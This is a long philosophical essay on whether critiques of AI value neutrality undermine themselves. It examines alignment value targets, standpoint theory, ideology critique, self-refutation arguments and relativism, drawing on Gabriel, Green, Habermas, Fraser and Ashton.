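# Do critiques of AI neutrality undermine themselves?

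## What do critics mean when they say AI values are never neutral?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want, or as the systems ought to. Anyone attempting this must choose a value target, which is what the system will be aligned with. The target might be the preferences of some group of people, a written set of principles, or what people would want if they understood their situation better.

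Since the late 2010s, some critics have argued that no set of values chosen for an AI is neutral, and that people who call one neutral are, knowingly or not, protecting those who chose it. These critics draw on standpoint theory and ideology critique. Standpoint theory, which grew out of Marxist and feminist thought, holds that what people can know depends on their place in society. Ideology critique examines how common beliefs help some people keep power. The usual reply is that the critics have a place in society too, so an argument that discredits everyone else's choice of values also discredits theirs. Whether this reply works depends largely on what the critics are claiming, and they make several claims at once.

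### Three value targets

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the phrase "aligned with human values" leaves open what a system should be aligned with. A system could follow a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, or moral values as she or her society defines them. These can easily conflict, as when a smoker's behaviour reveals a preference for cigarettes that does not serve her interests. The choice among them can therefore greatly affect what a system does.

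Target A is the averaged preferences of paid raters. Developers pay these raters to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward function, a formula that predicts how much raters would like an answer, and then adjust the model until its answers score highly. The usual methods treat raters as if they shared one set of tastes, so when raters disagree, the score blends their judgments.

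Target B is a set of principles that the developer writes. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published research proposing that language models should be helpful, honest and harmless. It calls its method of training a model on written principles Constitutional AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that other research groups had widely adopted these three words, some as a guiding principle and some by reusing the dataset built around them.

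Target C is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a future AI of enormous power. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this sense their volition. Finding it requires extrapolation, which means working out what Fred would choose if he were better placed.

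For humanity as a whole, the target is what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more corrects errors of fact, such as Fred's guess. Thinking faster reveals the simple plan a person would have found with another week's thought. Being more the people we wish we were excludes desires that people disown. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the murder is not part of his volition. Growing up together lets the imagined people influence one another, as real people do.

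The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and confused one of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement to steer humanity into a particular future than to rule one out. An extrapolation can fail by being unpredictable (he calls this spread), by contradicting itself (muddle), or by ending so far from the person's present outlook that she could not understand it (distance). If people's wishes are too chaotic, the AI should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing.

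None of this is a working method. Yudkowsky himself called the central step "something complicated". Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, later summarized the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which restricts it to an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets. Its advocates still have an argument against target B. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example that if the ancient Greeks had built such a machine and given it their own values, later generations would have had to live with those values. A developer who writes in "liberal democratic values" today takes the same risk, because after more discussion she would predictably want to change the definition.

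### Three senses of "neutral"

People who call a value target neutral may mean that it favours no contested moral or political outlook, but a target can fit that description in at least three ways.

A target is value-free if choosing it required no moral or political judgment. It is impartial in aim if those who chose it did not set out to advance one contested outlook and can defend it without assuming that any such outlook is correct. It is equal in effect if no outlook gains ground on another because of it once the system is running.

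A developer might forbid its chatbot to recommend a party at election time. This rule rests on a value judgment that a machine should not sway voters. It may well be impartial in aim, if the developer applies it to every party alike. But its effects may be unequal, because a new party that still has to be explained to voters may lose much more from the chatbot's silence than a governing party they all know.

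Gabriel defends only impartiality in aim. He denies that any technique lets developers avoid moral evaluation. He looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair, whether or not those principles are true. A critic who shows that some target is not value-free is therefore making a point Gabriel already accepts. To challenge his position, the critic has to show that impartiality in aim is also impossible, or that it is worth little when the effects are unequal.

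### Standpoint theory and ideology critique

Standpoint theory consists of three theses, and a person may accept one without the others.

According to the situated knowledge thesis, what people can know depends on their social position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives an example from the philosopher Terri Elliot, in which one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a great stack of stairs and no ramp. Both see the building correctly, but only the wheelchair user has reason to notice the stairs.

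The epistemic advantage thesis adds that some marginalised standpoints give better access to some truths than dominant ones do. The usual argument is that people under someone else's power have to understand both their own world and that of the people in power. Māori in colonial New Zealand, for example, learned English to get by, while the colonists could manage without the Māori language. The thesis is limited to some standpoints and some truths, so its defenders need not hold that the oppressed are better judges of everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* notes that limited claims of this type are uncontroversial, since car mechanics know better than car owners what is wrong with a car. A complete standpoint theory has to specify, among other things, which position has the advantage, over what subject matter, compared with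 whom, and why. In the classic versions, the subject matter is politically contested questions about the group's own subordination.

The achievement thesis distinguishes a standpoint from a perspective. Everyone has a perspective because of their position in society. A standpoint is a shared understanding that a group reaches through reflection and political struggle. The philosopher of science Sandra Harding writes that it is "not something that anyone can have simply by claiming it". The wheelchair user's view of the stairs is a perspective. She and others begin to form a standpoint when they work out together why so many buildings lack ramps and whose convenience the architects had in mind. People outside the group can join that work. Harding also used standpoint theory to argue that research should start from marginalised lives. She made this rule part of her proposal for "strong objectivity",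 under which inquirers examine their own values as critically as their results.

Ideology critique shows how a belief hides and sustains domination. A full critique claims that the belief is false or misleading, that people hold it because of their social position and not because of the evidence, and that its acceptance helps keep some people dominant. It typically targets beliefs that present an arrangement as natural or good for everybody when the arrangement suits one group.

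*Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018) retells a case that fits the pattern, although it does not analyse the case under these headings. In the 1920s, American cities turned to traffic engineers, as disinterested experts, to deal with the chaos that cars had brought to the streets. The engineers retimed the signals so that cars could flow freely, assuming that efficient traffic benefited everyone. That assumption was false, because pedestrians lost their place in the street. The engineers had also never examined it. And it served motorists, because it made a decision about whom streets were for look like a technical adjustment. Each of these charges needs its own evidence, since a person may hold a true belief for bad reasons, and a false belief may benefit nobody.

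### The four claims

Critics of AI neutrality seldom separate their claims, but there are four, and they differ a good deal in strength:

1. No value target is free of values.
2. Every value target reflects the standpoint of those who chose it.
3. Calling a value target neutral hides this and serves the powerful.
4. Some other target, or some other procedure for choosing one, would be better.

Claim 1 has the most careful arguments behind it. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) use the IQ test to argue that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, depend on values. "Intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, because calling someone intelligent both describes and praises them. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence therefore depends on which abilities seem worth having. Some psychologists have tried to avoid this problem by replacing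 intelligence with a statistic, Spearman's g, the hidden factor behind people's tendency to do similarly well across different mental tasks. But researchers still have to choose the tasks, and they still judge the resulting score partly by whether it predicts outcomes that people consider important. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that value-free benchmarks are neither possible nor desirable, but they leave room for a limited form of neutrality in science.

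Claim 1 is obviously true of target B, the developer's principles. It is also true of target A, even if its defenders say they merely measured what people like, because they first had to answer two questions that Gabriel raises: whose choices should go into the data, and should they include those of people who are plainly unethical? Choosing to rely on preferences is also an evaluation, and a common one. Of the 94 alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79 per cent did not say what they meant by values. In target C, the clause about the people we wish we were favours one part of Fred over another, which may be right but is not something Yudkowsky found by measurement.

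So claim 1 holds for all three. By itself it does little harm, since it rules out only the value-free sense of neutrality.

Claim 2 rests on the situated knowledge thesis. Green illustrates it with two imaginary societies, one in the desert whose scientists study how water evaporates, and one in the tundra whose scientists study how it freezes. Both follow the rules of good science, but neither learns what the other knows. Green adds that this does not make every scientific finding arbitrary. "Standpoint" in claim 2 has to be read loosely to mean a perspective, because a company's engineers need not have achieved anything through struggle.

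The best evidence about target A comes from developers. Smart and colleagues quote the OpenAI team that trained an early instruction-following model on raters' choices. The team described the model as aligned to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not to any broader notion of human values. Such candour was rare in the reviewers' sample of 94 papers, 91 per cent of which named no particular group whose values the system should follow. These figures are rough. The reviewers began from four much-cited papers and followed citations from 2016 to 2024, so the figures don't cover more recent work. Paired readers agreed only about 80 per cent of the time on whether a paper stated whose values it meant, which is modest agreement after allowing for chance. The figures on rater numbers are also inconsistent. The reviewers report that 29 papers gave the number of raters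 and that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not, which would require about 126 papers with human raters, more than the whole sample.

Nobody disputes that Target B reflects the outlook of whoever drafts the principles. Target C is the hard case for claim 2, because it draws on everyone alive. A critic can still argue that the way Yudkowsky idealises people reflects his own view of what it is to reason well. He gives them more information and faster thought. Someone from a tradition that values obedience to revelation, or deference to elders, would have idealised them differently and might have got a different answer.

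Claim 3 introduces ideology critique, and Green's version is the best known of those considered so far. He first posted it in 2018, in an earlier period of the debate, when the disputed systems were mostly tools for policing, sentencing and hiring. A revised version appeared in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021). Green was answering data scientists who say that taking political stances is not their job. He replies that they cannot avoid it, because everyone's background and interests shape their work. Trying to be neutral is itself political, he argues, though people notice only the politics of those who want change. To strive for neutrality, he writes, is "acquiescence to dominant social and political values, freezing the status quo in place".

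Green's main example is predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur. Its developers may think they stay out of politics by accepting the ordinary definition of crime. But police rarely enforce the law against wage theft, in which employers withhold pay they owe, so it never enters the discussion of what such software should predict. Yet by the figures Green cites, victims lose more to wage theft than to all other theft combined. The developers have taken a side without noticing, and the software gains an authority that an openly political choice would not have had.

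The example is persuasive evidence that leaving an unequal arrangement alone has unequal effects. It is less persuasive as a criticism of neutrality itself, because a police force that pursued all theft with the same zeal would be more impartial than the present one and would upset the status quo considerably. That thought is much of the reason Green's complaint about wage theft is persuasive. He has shown that false claims to impartiality protect existing power, but it remains open whether a genuine attempt at impartiality would do so.

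With target A, claim 3 applies when a developer describes the verdicts of a few dozen raters as "human preferences". The average may also favour existing arrangements because people who have had little learn to want little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A system that satisfies their preferences can therefore entrench their disadvantage. With target B, Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives based on the company's claim that Constitutional AI is value-aligned, without any independent evaluation. If that is right, the label helped sell the models, but it does not follow that the principles are bad or that the company meant to mislead. Target C has no effects yet because nobody has built it. The danger is that somebody will claim to act on humanity's deeper wishes while people are protesting. Yudkowsky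 saw this himself, and would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred objected.

Claim 4 is the constructive one. Green wants data scientists to ground their work in a politics of social justice. He contrasts building a better algorithm for deciding whom to jail before trial with abolishing pretrial detention and cash bail. A developer who asks only whether the algorithm improves on current practice never compares the two. Smart and colleagues want alignment researchers to learn from anthropology and to treat values as things people work out in particular cultures instead of as fixed individual preferences. For the three targets, similar proposals might mean choosing raters from the groups a system affects most (A), drafting principles with those groups (B), or replacing the imagined conversation of an idealised humanity with a real one (C).

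Each of these may be an improvement, but judging that requires a standard. Green asks data scientists to state their principles and argue about them openly, though he doesn't expect them all to share one political vision. A developer who openly puts public order first and builds predictive policing on that basis has done what he asks. Green would still think she is wrong, but the demand for openness doesn't explain why. He also needs a reason for preferring equality to order that does more than state his own position.

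Claims 2 and 4 seem hard to reconcile. Anyone who asserts claim 4 has to rank value targets and needs some basis for the ranking. But according to claim 2, every choice of values reflects somebody's standpoint, and choosing a basis for the ranking looks like one more such choice. Philosophers of science call a similar problem the bias paradox, the tension between holding that every view is partial and faulting some views for being partial. Much depends on what "reflects" means in claim 2. If it means only that people's positions influence which values they choose, then the choice can still be a good one, just as a mechanic's diagnosis can be good even though the mechanic's experience influenced it. If it means that a choice of values has no justification outside the standpoint it came from, then the critics can say that they prefer their own target to A, B or C, but they cannot say that anyone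 else should.

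## In what ways could the critique refute itself?

People who say that critics of neutrality refute themselves may mean any of three things. The first is that the critics' claim applies to itself and is therefore false, which is self-refutation in the strict sense. The second is that, in arguing, critics rely on something they deny, which philosophers call a performative contradiction. The third is that critics condemn some value targets and recommend others without any standard for telling good from bad.

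These accusations threaten different claims. Strict self-refutation would defeat claims 1 and 2, that no target is free of values and that every target reflects a standpoint. Performative contradiction bears mostly on claim 3, because anyone who accuses a developer of hiding something relies on a difference between what is true and what it suits the developer to say. The lack of a standard leaves claims 1 and 2 unharmed but badly damages claim 4, that some other target or procedure would be better. It also damages claim 3 when critics mean it as a complaint, since serving the powerful is a fault only if some uses of power are wrong.

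### Claims that apply to themselves

The classic case of strict self-refutation is in Plato's *Theaetetus*. The sophist Protagoras had taught that man is the measure of all things, which Socrates takes to mean that whatever appears to a person is so for that person. Socrates replies that hardly anyone agrees. In a war, an illness or a storm at sea, people look for someone who knows better than they do, so they evidently believe that some opinions are wiser than others. Since Protagoras holds that everyone's opinions are true, he must accept that their opinion that he is wrong is true. They don't concede that he is right, so everyone, including Protagoras, ends up disputing his doctrine.

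Many commentators have found a gap in this argument. Protagoras said only that opinions are true *for* the people who hold them, so he can admit that his doctrine is false for his opponents while keeping it true for himself. Plato drops the "for them" when he concludes that the doctrine is false. The historian of philosophy Luca Castagnoli, in *«Everything Is True», «Everything Is False»*, suggests that ancient arguments of this type were never meant to establish whether a proposition is true or false. On his reading, Socrates shows that Protagoras cannot defend his position in a debate, because he has no way to contradict opponents who say that he is wrong, and not merely wrong for them.

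Modern discussions mostly start from a formal analysis by the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1964). Mackie studied phrases that turn one proposition into another, such as "John knows that" or "I am shouting that". As Brandon explains in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth* (1982), trouble arises when someone applies such a phrase to the statement that no proposition fits it. If *d* is the phrase, that statement is ¬∃*p*(*dp*), "there is no *p* such that *dp*". Mackie found three kinds of trouble.

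Mackie distinguishes three kinds of self-refutation. In pragmatic self-refutation, the way a claim is delivered makes it false. A man who shouts that he is not shouting anything is wrong, but he would have been right if he had written it down instead. Absolute self-refutation is worse, because no change of delivery helps. John cannot know that he knows nothing, because if he knew it, it would be true, and yet there would be one thing he knew. Operational self-refutation lies between these two. "I believe nothing" may be true of a man in a coma, but he could never coherently assert it, because anyone who seriously asserts something is committed to believing it.

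Mackie also counted "nothing is true" as absolutely self-refuting. Suppose that nothing is true. Whenever something is the case, the statement that it is the case is true, so "nothing is true" is itself true. Something is therefore true, which contradicts the supposition. Castagnoli objects that the second step begs the question, because someone who holds that nothing is true would not accept that rule about truth. He suggests that an argument counts as a self-refutation only if the thesis's defender has granted every premise or must grant it because of the thesis.

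That condition is very useful for judging the charge against AI's critics. Claim 2 is about value targets, and it is not itself a value target, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to itself at all. The objector first has to widen it, and can then argue as follows:

1. Every claim about society reflects the standpoint of whoever makes it.
2. The first statement is a claim about society.
3. So the first statement reflects the standpoint of whoever makes it.
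4. A claim that reflects a standpoint is false, or at least unjustified.
5. So the first statement is false, or at least unjustified.

The critic can accept everything down to line 3. "Every sentence has an author" applies to itself in the same way and is still true. The objection depends on line 4, which the objector has added and most critics have no reason to accept. Green's imaginary desert scientists know a good deal about evaporation because of where they live, and what they know is correct. Similarly, if no claim about AI is free of values, then Claim 1 isn't either, since somebody thought the matter worth raising, but that doesn't make it false.

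Some critics accept line 4 when it suits them. A critic who dismisses a developer's argument just because the developer is rich, or works for Google, assumes that coming from a social position discredits a claim. She then has little ground to object when the developer asks about her own position. But she can give up that inference and still hold claim 2, which is not at fault.

Suppose a critic asserts that no claim is better supported than any other, and somebody asks why. If she offers a reason, she is treating her statement as better supported than its denial, and so she has supplied a counterexample to it. The philosopher Harvey Siegel makes this complaint about relativism generally. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) quotes him as saying that defending the doctrine "requires one to give it up".

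In Mackie's terms, the self-refutation here is operational. The argument proves only that nobody can give reasons for denying that some claims are better supported than others, not that some claims are in fact better supported. The critic could retreat, as Protagoras could, to saying that her claim is better supported only relative to her own standpoint. That is consistent, but it gives a developer with another standpoint no reason to listen. She doesn't need to say that no claim is better supported than any other. Claims 1 and 2 don't depend on it, and claim 4 can't be defended if it is true, because "this target is better than that one" would then have no more support than the reverse.

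### Arguing against reason

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the charge of performative contradiction famous when he directed it at his own teachers, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. Their 1940s book *Dialectic of Enlightenment* argued that reason had promised to free people from fear but had become a means for them to dominate nature and one another. Habermas called it their "most nihilistic book" in his reply, *The Entwinement of Myth and Enlightenment* (1982).

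In Habermas's account, older ideology critics could judge a society by the ideals it professed. When employers praised freedom and equality, for example, a Marxist could point out how little of either their workers had. Horkheimer and Adorno, as Habermas reads them, came to suspect the ideals as well, and finally reason itself. Yet they kept writing arguments, and anyone who offers an argument expects readers to be moved by reasons. Habermas's objection is roughly that if reason is only domination, their own arguments are domination too.

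Scholars dispute whether the two men held so sweeping a view. *Redeeming Reason* (1998) rejects the common reading of the book as a wholesale attack on rationality and blames Habermas for that reading's popularity. Pickford, in *Reason and Self-Reflection in Dialectic of Enlightenment* (2025), argues that the charge depends on a particular view of what it is to exercise reason. He also considers a rival reading, from Axel Honneth and others, that the book is meant to change how readers see their society, not to prove a thesis. This avoids the contradiction, but Pickford notes, and Honneth concedes, that on this reading it is hard to explain how readers could turn what they have come to see into judgments that are true or false. Any critic of AI who says she is only offering a new perspective faces the same difficulty. A new perspective on predictive policing matters because it lets people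 notice things such as unpaid wages, and the claim that wages went unpaid is either true or false.

Habermas brought a similar charge against Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian of prisons, clinics and sexuality. Foucault studied what he called regimes of power/knowledge, the practices and institutions that settle what counts as knowledge in a given period and who may claim to have it. Habermas objected that if all knowledge is a product of power, so is Foucault's. In *Foucault on Modern Power* (1981), the American philosopher Nancy Fraser asks why Foucault declines to consider whether the regimes he studies produce true beliefs. The seriousness of Habermas's objection depends on the answer. If Foucault sets the question aside only as a method, much as a historian of medicine may describe bloodletting without saying whether it worked, he doesn't contradict himself. But if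 he holds that no such question has an answer that is valid across regimes, his own histories can't claim that validity either. Fraser finds evidence for both readings in his writings, but more for the second.

In *The Last Word*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1997) reached a parallel conclusion independently of the Frankfurt dispute. His opponents try to "get outside" a form of thought. Simon Blackburn, in his *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word*, explains this as looking at ourselves as thinkers from a biological, psychological, economic or political point of view. Someone who does this may conclude that logic or ethics is only a habit of her species or class. But she reached that conclusion by reasoning from evidence, so she trusts that reasoning while distrusting the rest. Nagel recommends asking of any general claim about truth whether it applies to itself. He thinks many forms of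 subjectivism then either contradict themselves or amount only to the claim that we believe whatever we believe.

Nagel's argument is good, but it establishes less than defenders of neutrality might hope. Brandon shows why in discussing a similar argument by the legal philosopher John Finnis, who claimed that nobody can coherently deny that truth is worth pursuing. Brandon agrees that a person who seriously asserts something must think *some* truth is worth knowing, but it doesn't follow that she must think *every* truth is. Similarly, a critic who argues against AI companies has to trust some reasoning and evidence, but she doesn't have to trust the companies' benchmarks or the economists' assumption that choices reveal what people value.

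The argument also doesn't carry over easily from facts to values. A critic could rely on logic and statistics throughout and still hold that moral judgments only express the speaker's feelings. *The (Very) Last Word*, a review of Nagel's book in the magazine First Things, concedes that showing that a subjectivist contradicts herself may be harder in ethics than in logic. It adds that people who call morality subjective often argue about practical questions as if much more than their own feelings were at stake. This is suggestive, but it concerns how people behave, and a determined subjectivist could avoid arguing that way.

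So the charge of performative contradiction applies to critics who extend claim 3 from particular beliefs to reasoning itself. Few critics of AI do this. Green, for example, supports his complaint about wage theft with figures. Nagel objects to people who call a view parochial to show that nothing is right, rather than as a first step towards showing that the view is mistaken. Green calls a view parochial and then tries to show that it is mistaken.

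### The missing standard

A critic can escape both of these charges and still be unable to say why anybody should prefer her value target to a company's. Fraser raised this objection to Foucault in 1981. She admired his histories, which she thought had shown that modern power works more through small routines in schools, hospitals and prisons than through a king's commands. In the Panopticon, a prison with a central watchtower designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, inmates never know whether a guard is looking, so they learn to watch themselves. Foucault describes this power while setting aside the usual question of whether it is legitimate. Yet he also calls it domination and subjugation and urges people to resist it, which leads Fraser to ask, "Why is struggle preferable to submission?"

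Fraser considers several answers Foucault could give. He sometimes said that he was using the language of war, in which words like "domination" merely describe who is beating whom. But describing a war doesn't give anyone a reason to join a side, and Foucault denied that power belongs to one side anyway. He may have had a new moral framework to replace the liberal one of rights and limits, but Fraser finds no sign of one. Or he may have relied on liberal ideals all along, as Marx did when he showed that the supposedly free and equal wage contract was coercive and lopsided. That would explain why readers find the Panopticon appalling, since it treats people as objects to be managed and ignores their dignity. But Foucault regarded those ideals as instruments of domination, so he could not openly use them.

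Fraser traces the difficulty to Foucault's use of the word "power". All social practices constrain people, and the constraint often makes the practice possible, as the rules of grammar let people understand one another. So nobody can object to a practice merely because it constrains people. But Foucault also uses "power" for extracting knowledge from people by coercion, which is much more sinister and may well be avoidable. Calling both "power" hides the distinction a critic most needs. Fraser concludes that Foucault needs a way to tell acceptable forms of power from unacceptable ones.

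Critics of AI neutrality face this problem. Claims 1 and 2 also apply to the critic's own target, so "It isn't neutral" cannot be an objection to any particular target. It is a good reply to a company that claims to be neutral, because it shows that the company is wrong. But if the company says, "Yes, these are our values," the critic has to explain what is wrong with those values.

The philosopher Fabian Freyenhagen replies on Foucault's behalf in *A minimum of domination* (2026). In a January 1984 interview, three years after Fraser's article, Foucault said that people cannot abolish relations of power but should try to conduct them "with a minimum of domination". He described power as trying to influence what others do, which leaves them room to resist or reverse the relationship. Domination is power that has become more or less fixed. Freyenhagen argues that minimizing domination is an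 openly stated standard, and that a person can oppose an evil without having a theory of the good. He thinks critics missed the standard because they were looking for a positive ideal with a philosophical foundation.

I find nothing to quarrel with in that last point.

Freyenhagen's reply meets part of Fraser's objection, because "keep domination to a minimum" does distinguish some arrangements from others. A prison run on fixed and secret rules meets that standard less well than one where inmates can appeal. But stating a standard doesn't justify it. A warden who values order more than the inmates' freedom would now understand Foucault's objection to the prison but still have no reason to share it. Freyenhagen regards the demand for foundations as question-begging, and he may be right about foundations, but the warden is asking only for a reason that could carry some weight with him.

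### Which critics of AI state a standard?

The philosopher Rosalie Waelen proposes that AI ethics is already a critical theory, meaning a study of power in society that aims to change it for the sake of human emancipation. She defines emancipation as overcoming social domination, and empowerment as widening what people can do, individually or together. She then translates the most common principles in AI guidelines into these terms. Transparency empowers people because it lets them find out how a system reached a decision about them. Privacy gives them control over information about themselves. Justice protects them from unequal power relations.

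This standard is plainly not neutral. Under it, a chatbot that satisfies its users but makes them steadily more dependent on it has a serious defect, even if the raters liked its answers. Waelen's defence of the standard is weaker. She argues mainly that the existing principles share its aim, which should persuade people who accept those principles. She allows that an ethics based on Confucianism, Daoism or Ubuntu might give less weight to the individual's emancipation, but replies that guidelines from South Korea and China resemble Western ones. However, a list of principles from a government or a technology company is weak evidence of what a philosophical tradition would support. Her standard also needs a way to settle conflicts. Predictive policing may empower residents who are afraid of burglars and disempower the young men whom the police stop, and the aim of empowering people doesn't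 settle whose claim is stronger.

Rainer Mühlhoff's *The Ethics of AI* (2025) is harder to classify. It ends with a manifesto for a "power-aware" ethics, which says ethicists should start with critique, asking how the present form of AI came to seem natural and who gains from it, and only then judge what is wrong and what the state should regulate. Mühlhoff has little patience with scholars who stop at critique. He also has little interest in aligning AI systems with values, and thinks democratic regulation should align the companies instead.

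Mühlhoff does say what he objects to. For him, the moral question is whose interests AI serves and whom it exploits and subjugates. This is the right topic, but to call something exploitation is already to judge it unfair. Millions of people use free services that collect their data, and many of them think the bargain is fair. To show that it is exploitation, as he claims, Mühlhoff needs an account of what makes a bargain unfair. He could draw one from notions he already uses, such as privacy, autonomy and self-determination, but these are closely related to the liberal ideals whose individualism he criticises, so he is in something like the position Fraser described.

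Mühlhoff also says openly that he hopes to convince sympathetic readers and build alliances among them, not to win over sceptics by argument. At one point he recommends viewing AI as a network of people, data and machines rather than as an independent agent, because this view "opens up a critical viewpoint", not because it is truer. Writing for sympathetic readers is sensible for a political organiser, since movements seldom begin by persuading their opponents. But Mühlhoff also wants laws, which bind sceptics too. A person who has to obey a rule about AI may reasonably ask for a reason that does not depend on already agreeing with the people who wrote it. His appeal to open and inclusive public debate suggests that he would want her to have such a reason.

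Other critics leave the standard largely implicit. Green calls for open argument about principles but does not explain how such an argument could be settled. Smart and colleagues recommend turning to anthropology, which leaves a similar gap. A culture can develop cruel values as well as kind ones, and a developer cannot learn which to build in just from a description of them.

### What would answer the objection

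The serious charge is that the critics lack a standard. They can answer the other two charges without giving up anything they need. They can avoid strict self-refutation by not treating a claim's origin as proof that it is false, and performative contradiction by criticising particular uses of reason rather than reason itself. But without a standard they lose claim 4, which is the claim that matters to anyone who has to choose a value target.

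To answer this objection, critics need a standard that is not neutral, since a neutral one would make claim 1 false. The standard has to favour some targets over others for a reason other than their lack of neutrality, and critics have to apply it to their own proposals as strictly as to a company's. They also have to be able to defend it to people who do not already share it, starting from something those people have reason to accept.

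Green's own example suggests what such a defence might look like. A police chief might care about protecting property and not at all about social justice. A critic will not persuade him by saying that his software reflects a privileged standpoint. If she says that it ignores the kind of theft that costs victims most, she gives him a reason based on what he already values. To answer her, he would have to change the software, dispute the figures or explain why that kind of theft matters less. He may refuse, but a defence can be good even when a stubborn listener rejects it. The test is whether it gives him a reason he ought to take seriously. This example is easy because the chief already cares about theft. It is much harder to find a reason for someone who fully understands the facts and is content with who benefits.

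A critic might object that having to justify her view to opponents is itself a liberal demand and tends to favour people practised at debate. She can refuse to do it, but then she can no longer say that developers ought to adopt her target, only that she and her allies intend to make them adopt it.

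## If every value target reflects a standpoint, can one still be better than another?

A critic who wants developers to adopt her value target needs a reason that carries some weight with people who don't already share her outlook. According to the relativism objection, she cannot have one, because any reason she gives will come from her own standpoint. The objection runs as follows:

1. Every choice of value target reflects the standpoint of whoever makes it.
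2. Ranking value targets is also a choice about values, so every reason for ranking one above another reflects a standpoint too.
3. So no reason can show that one value target is better than another.

Line 3 doesn't follow from the other two. The missing premise is that a reason can show one target to be better only if the reason itself reflects no standpoint. People who raise the objection seldom state this premise, perhaps because it sounds like ordinary fairness, such as not letting a member of one team referee the match. But a referee also has a standpoint, shaped by where she learned the game, and the players accept her decisions because she applies rules they all accept.

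If reasons about value targets reflect standpoints only as a mechanic's diagnosis reflects her experience, the missing premise is false. The objection is more serious if a reason has no force outside the standpoint it came from. That would be relativism, and philosophers disagree about whether standpoint theory leads to it.

### Relativism without equal validity

The philosopher Martin Kusch divides relativism into several components. Natalie Ashton, in *Relativising Epistemic Advantage*, uses three of them to examine standpoint theory:

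- **Dependence:** a belief is justified or unjustified only relative to a system or practice for deciding what to believe.
- **Plurality:** there are, have been or could be several such systems.
- **Symmetry:** nobody may rank the systems.

Symmetry between systems can mean non-neutrality, the claim that there is no neutral way to evaluate them, or equal validity, the claim that they are all equally correct. Ashton (2020), in *Relativism in Feminist Epistemologies*, points out that equal validity is itself a ranking, in which all systems tie. Non-neutrality allows rankings as long as nobody claims that they are neutral.

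Equal validity conflicts with Dependence. Suppose someone says that all standpoints are equally good. By Dependence, any justification for this has to come from some standpoint. If she accepts that, she is describing how things look from her own standpoint, and people with other standpoints may still rank some above others. If she means that everybody ought to agree whatever their standpoint, she is claiming a justification that depends on none, and she has given up Dependence. All standpoints might still be equally good, because Dependence concerns what people can justify and not what is true, but a consistent relativist cannot claim a neutral justification for saying so.

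This matters for AI because it is tempting to end an argument by claiming equal validity. A developer under criticism may say that her company's principles are one group's values, the critics' principles are another's, and neither set is better. She owes a reason for ranking the two sets as equal, just as the critic owes one for ranking them unequally, even though her claim sounds modest. The claim also favors her company, because if nothing is better than its current target, it has no reason to replace it.

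Standpoint theorists usually deny that they are relativists, citing the epistemic advantage thesis, which ranks some standpoints above others on some subjects. Ashton replies that this thesis rules out only the view that all standpoints are equally valid. Her main example is the philosopher José Medina, who traces the advantage to character. On his account, people brought up to dominate tend to become arrogant and closed-minded, while people brought up to defer have had to take other people's views seriously, so they get more practice at balancing several perspectives. Medina denies that balance means giving every perspective equal weight, so he rejects equal validity. But whoever decides when the balance is right does so from a standpoint. Ashton thinks the same holds for all standpoint theories, because if justification depends on social position, so does the justification for ranking social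 positions.

Ashton doesn't regard this relativism as bad news. Sandra Harding had worried that dominant groups use relativism to dismiss what oppressed people say as only relatively justified. Ashton answers that if all justification is relative, what dominant groups say is also only relatively justified, so the dismissal gives them no advantage. A critic can therefore still call her own value target better than a company's, as long as she admits that she is judging from a standpoint. Ashton thinks that nobody who really accepts standpoint theory should want to claim more than that.

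### Is a non-neutral ranking any use?

Ashton's position is consistent, but it may not help much in an argument. Claudio Cormick (2022), in *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness*, objects that such a ranking is circular. If people can see that the workers' standpoint is best only after they have adopted it, they cannot adopt it because it is best. Suppose that, from their standpoint, delivery riders judge a value target drafted with riders to be best for the app that assigns their work, while the company's shareholders, from theirs, judge the company's own target to be best. Non-neutrality permits both rankings and gives the riders no argument to offer the shareholders.

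One answer is to exempt rankings of standpoints from the rule that everything depends on a standpoint. Cormick finds something close to this in the Marxist writer Michael Löwy, who held that nobody can do social science outside a class viewpoint. Löwy added that the workers' viewpoint is more reliable, because workers need the truth while their employers benefit from illusions. Cormick replies that this argument assumes employers oppress workers, which is the sort of belief that, according to Löwy, nobody can assess without taking a class viewpoint.

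A standpoint theorist could instead allow that people can learn some facts about society without a special standpoint, but then she may not need the standpoint. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh made this complaint about Marx, arguing that Marx must already have known what capitalism was like to say that workers see it correctly.

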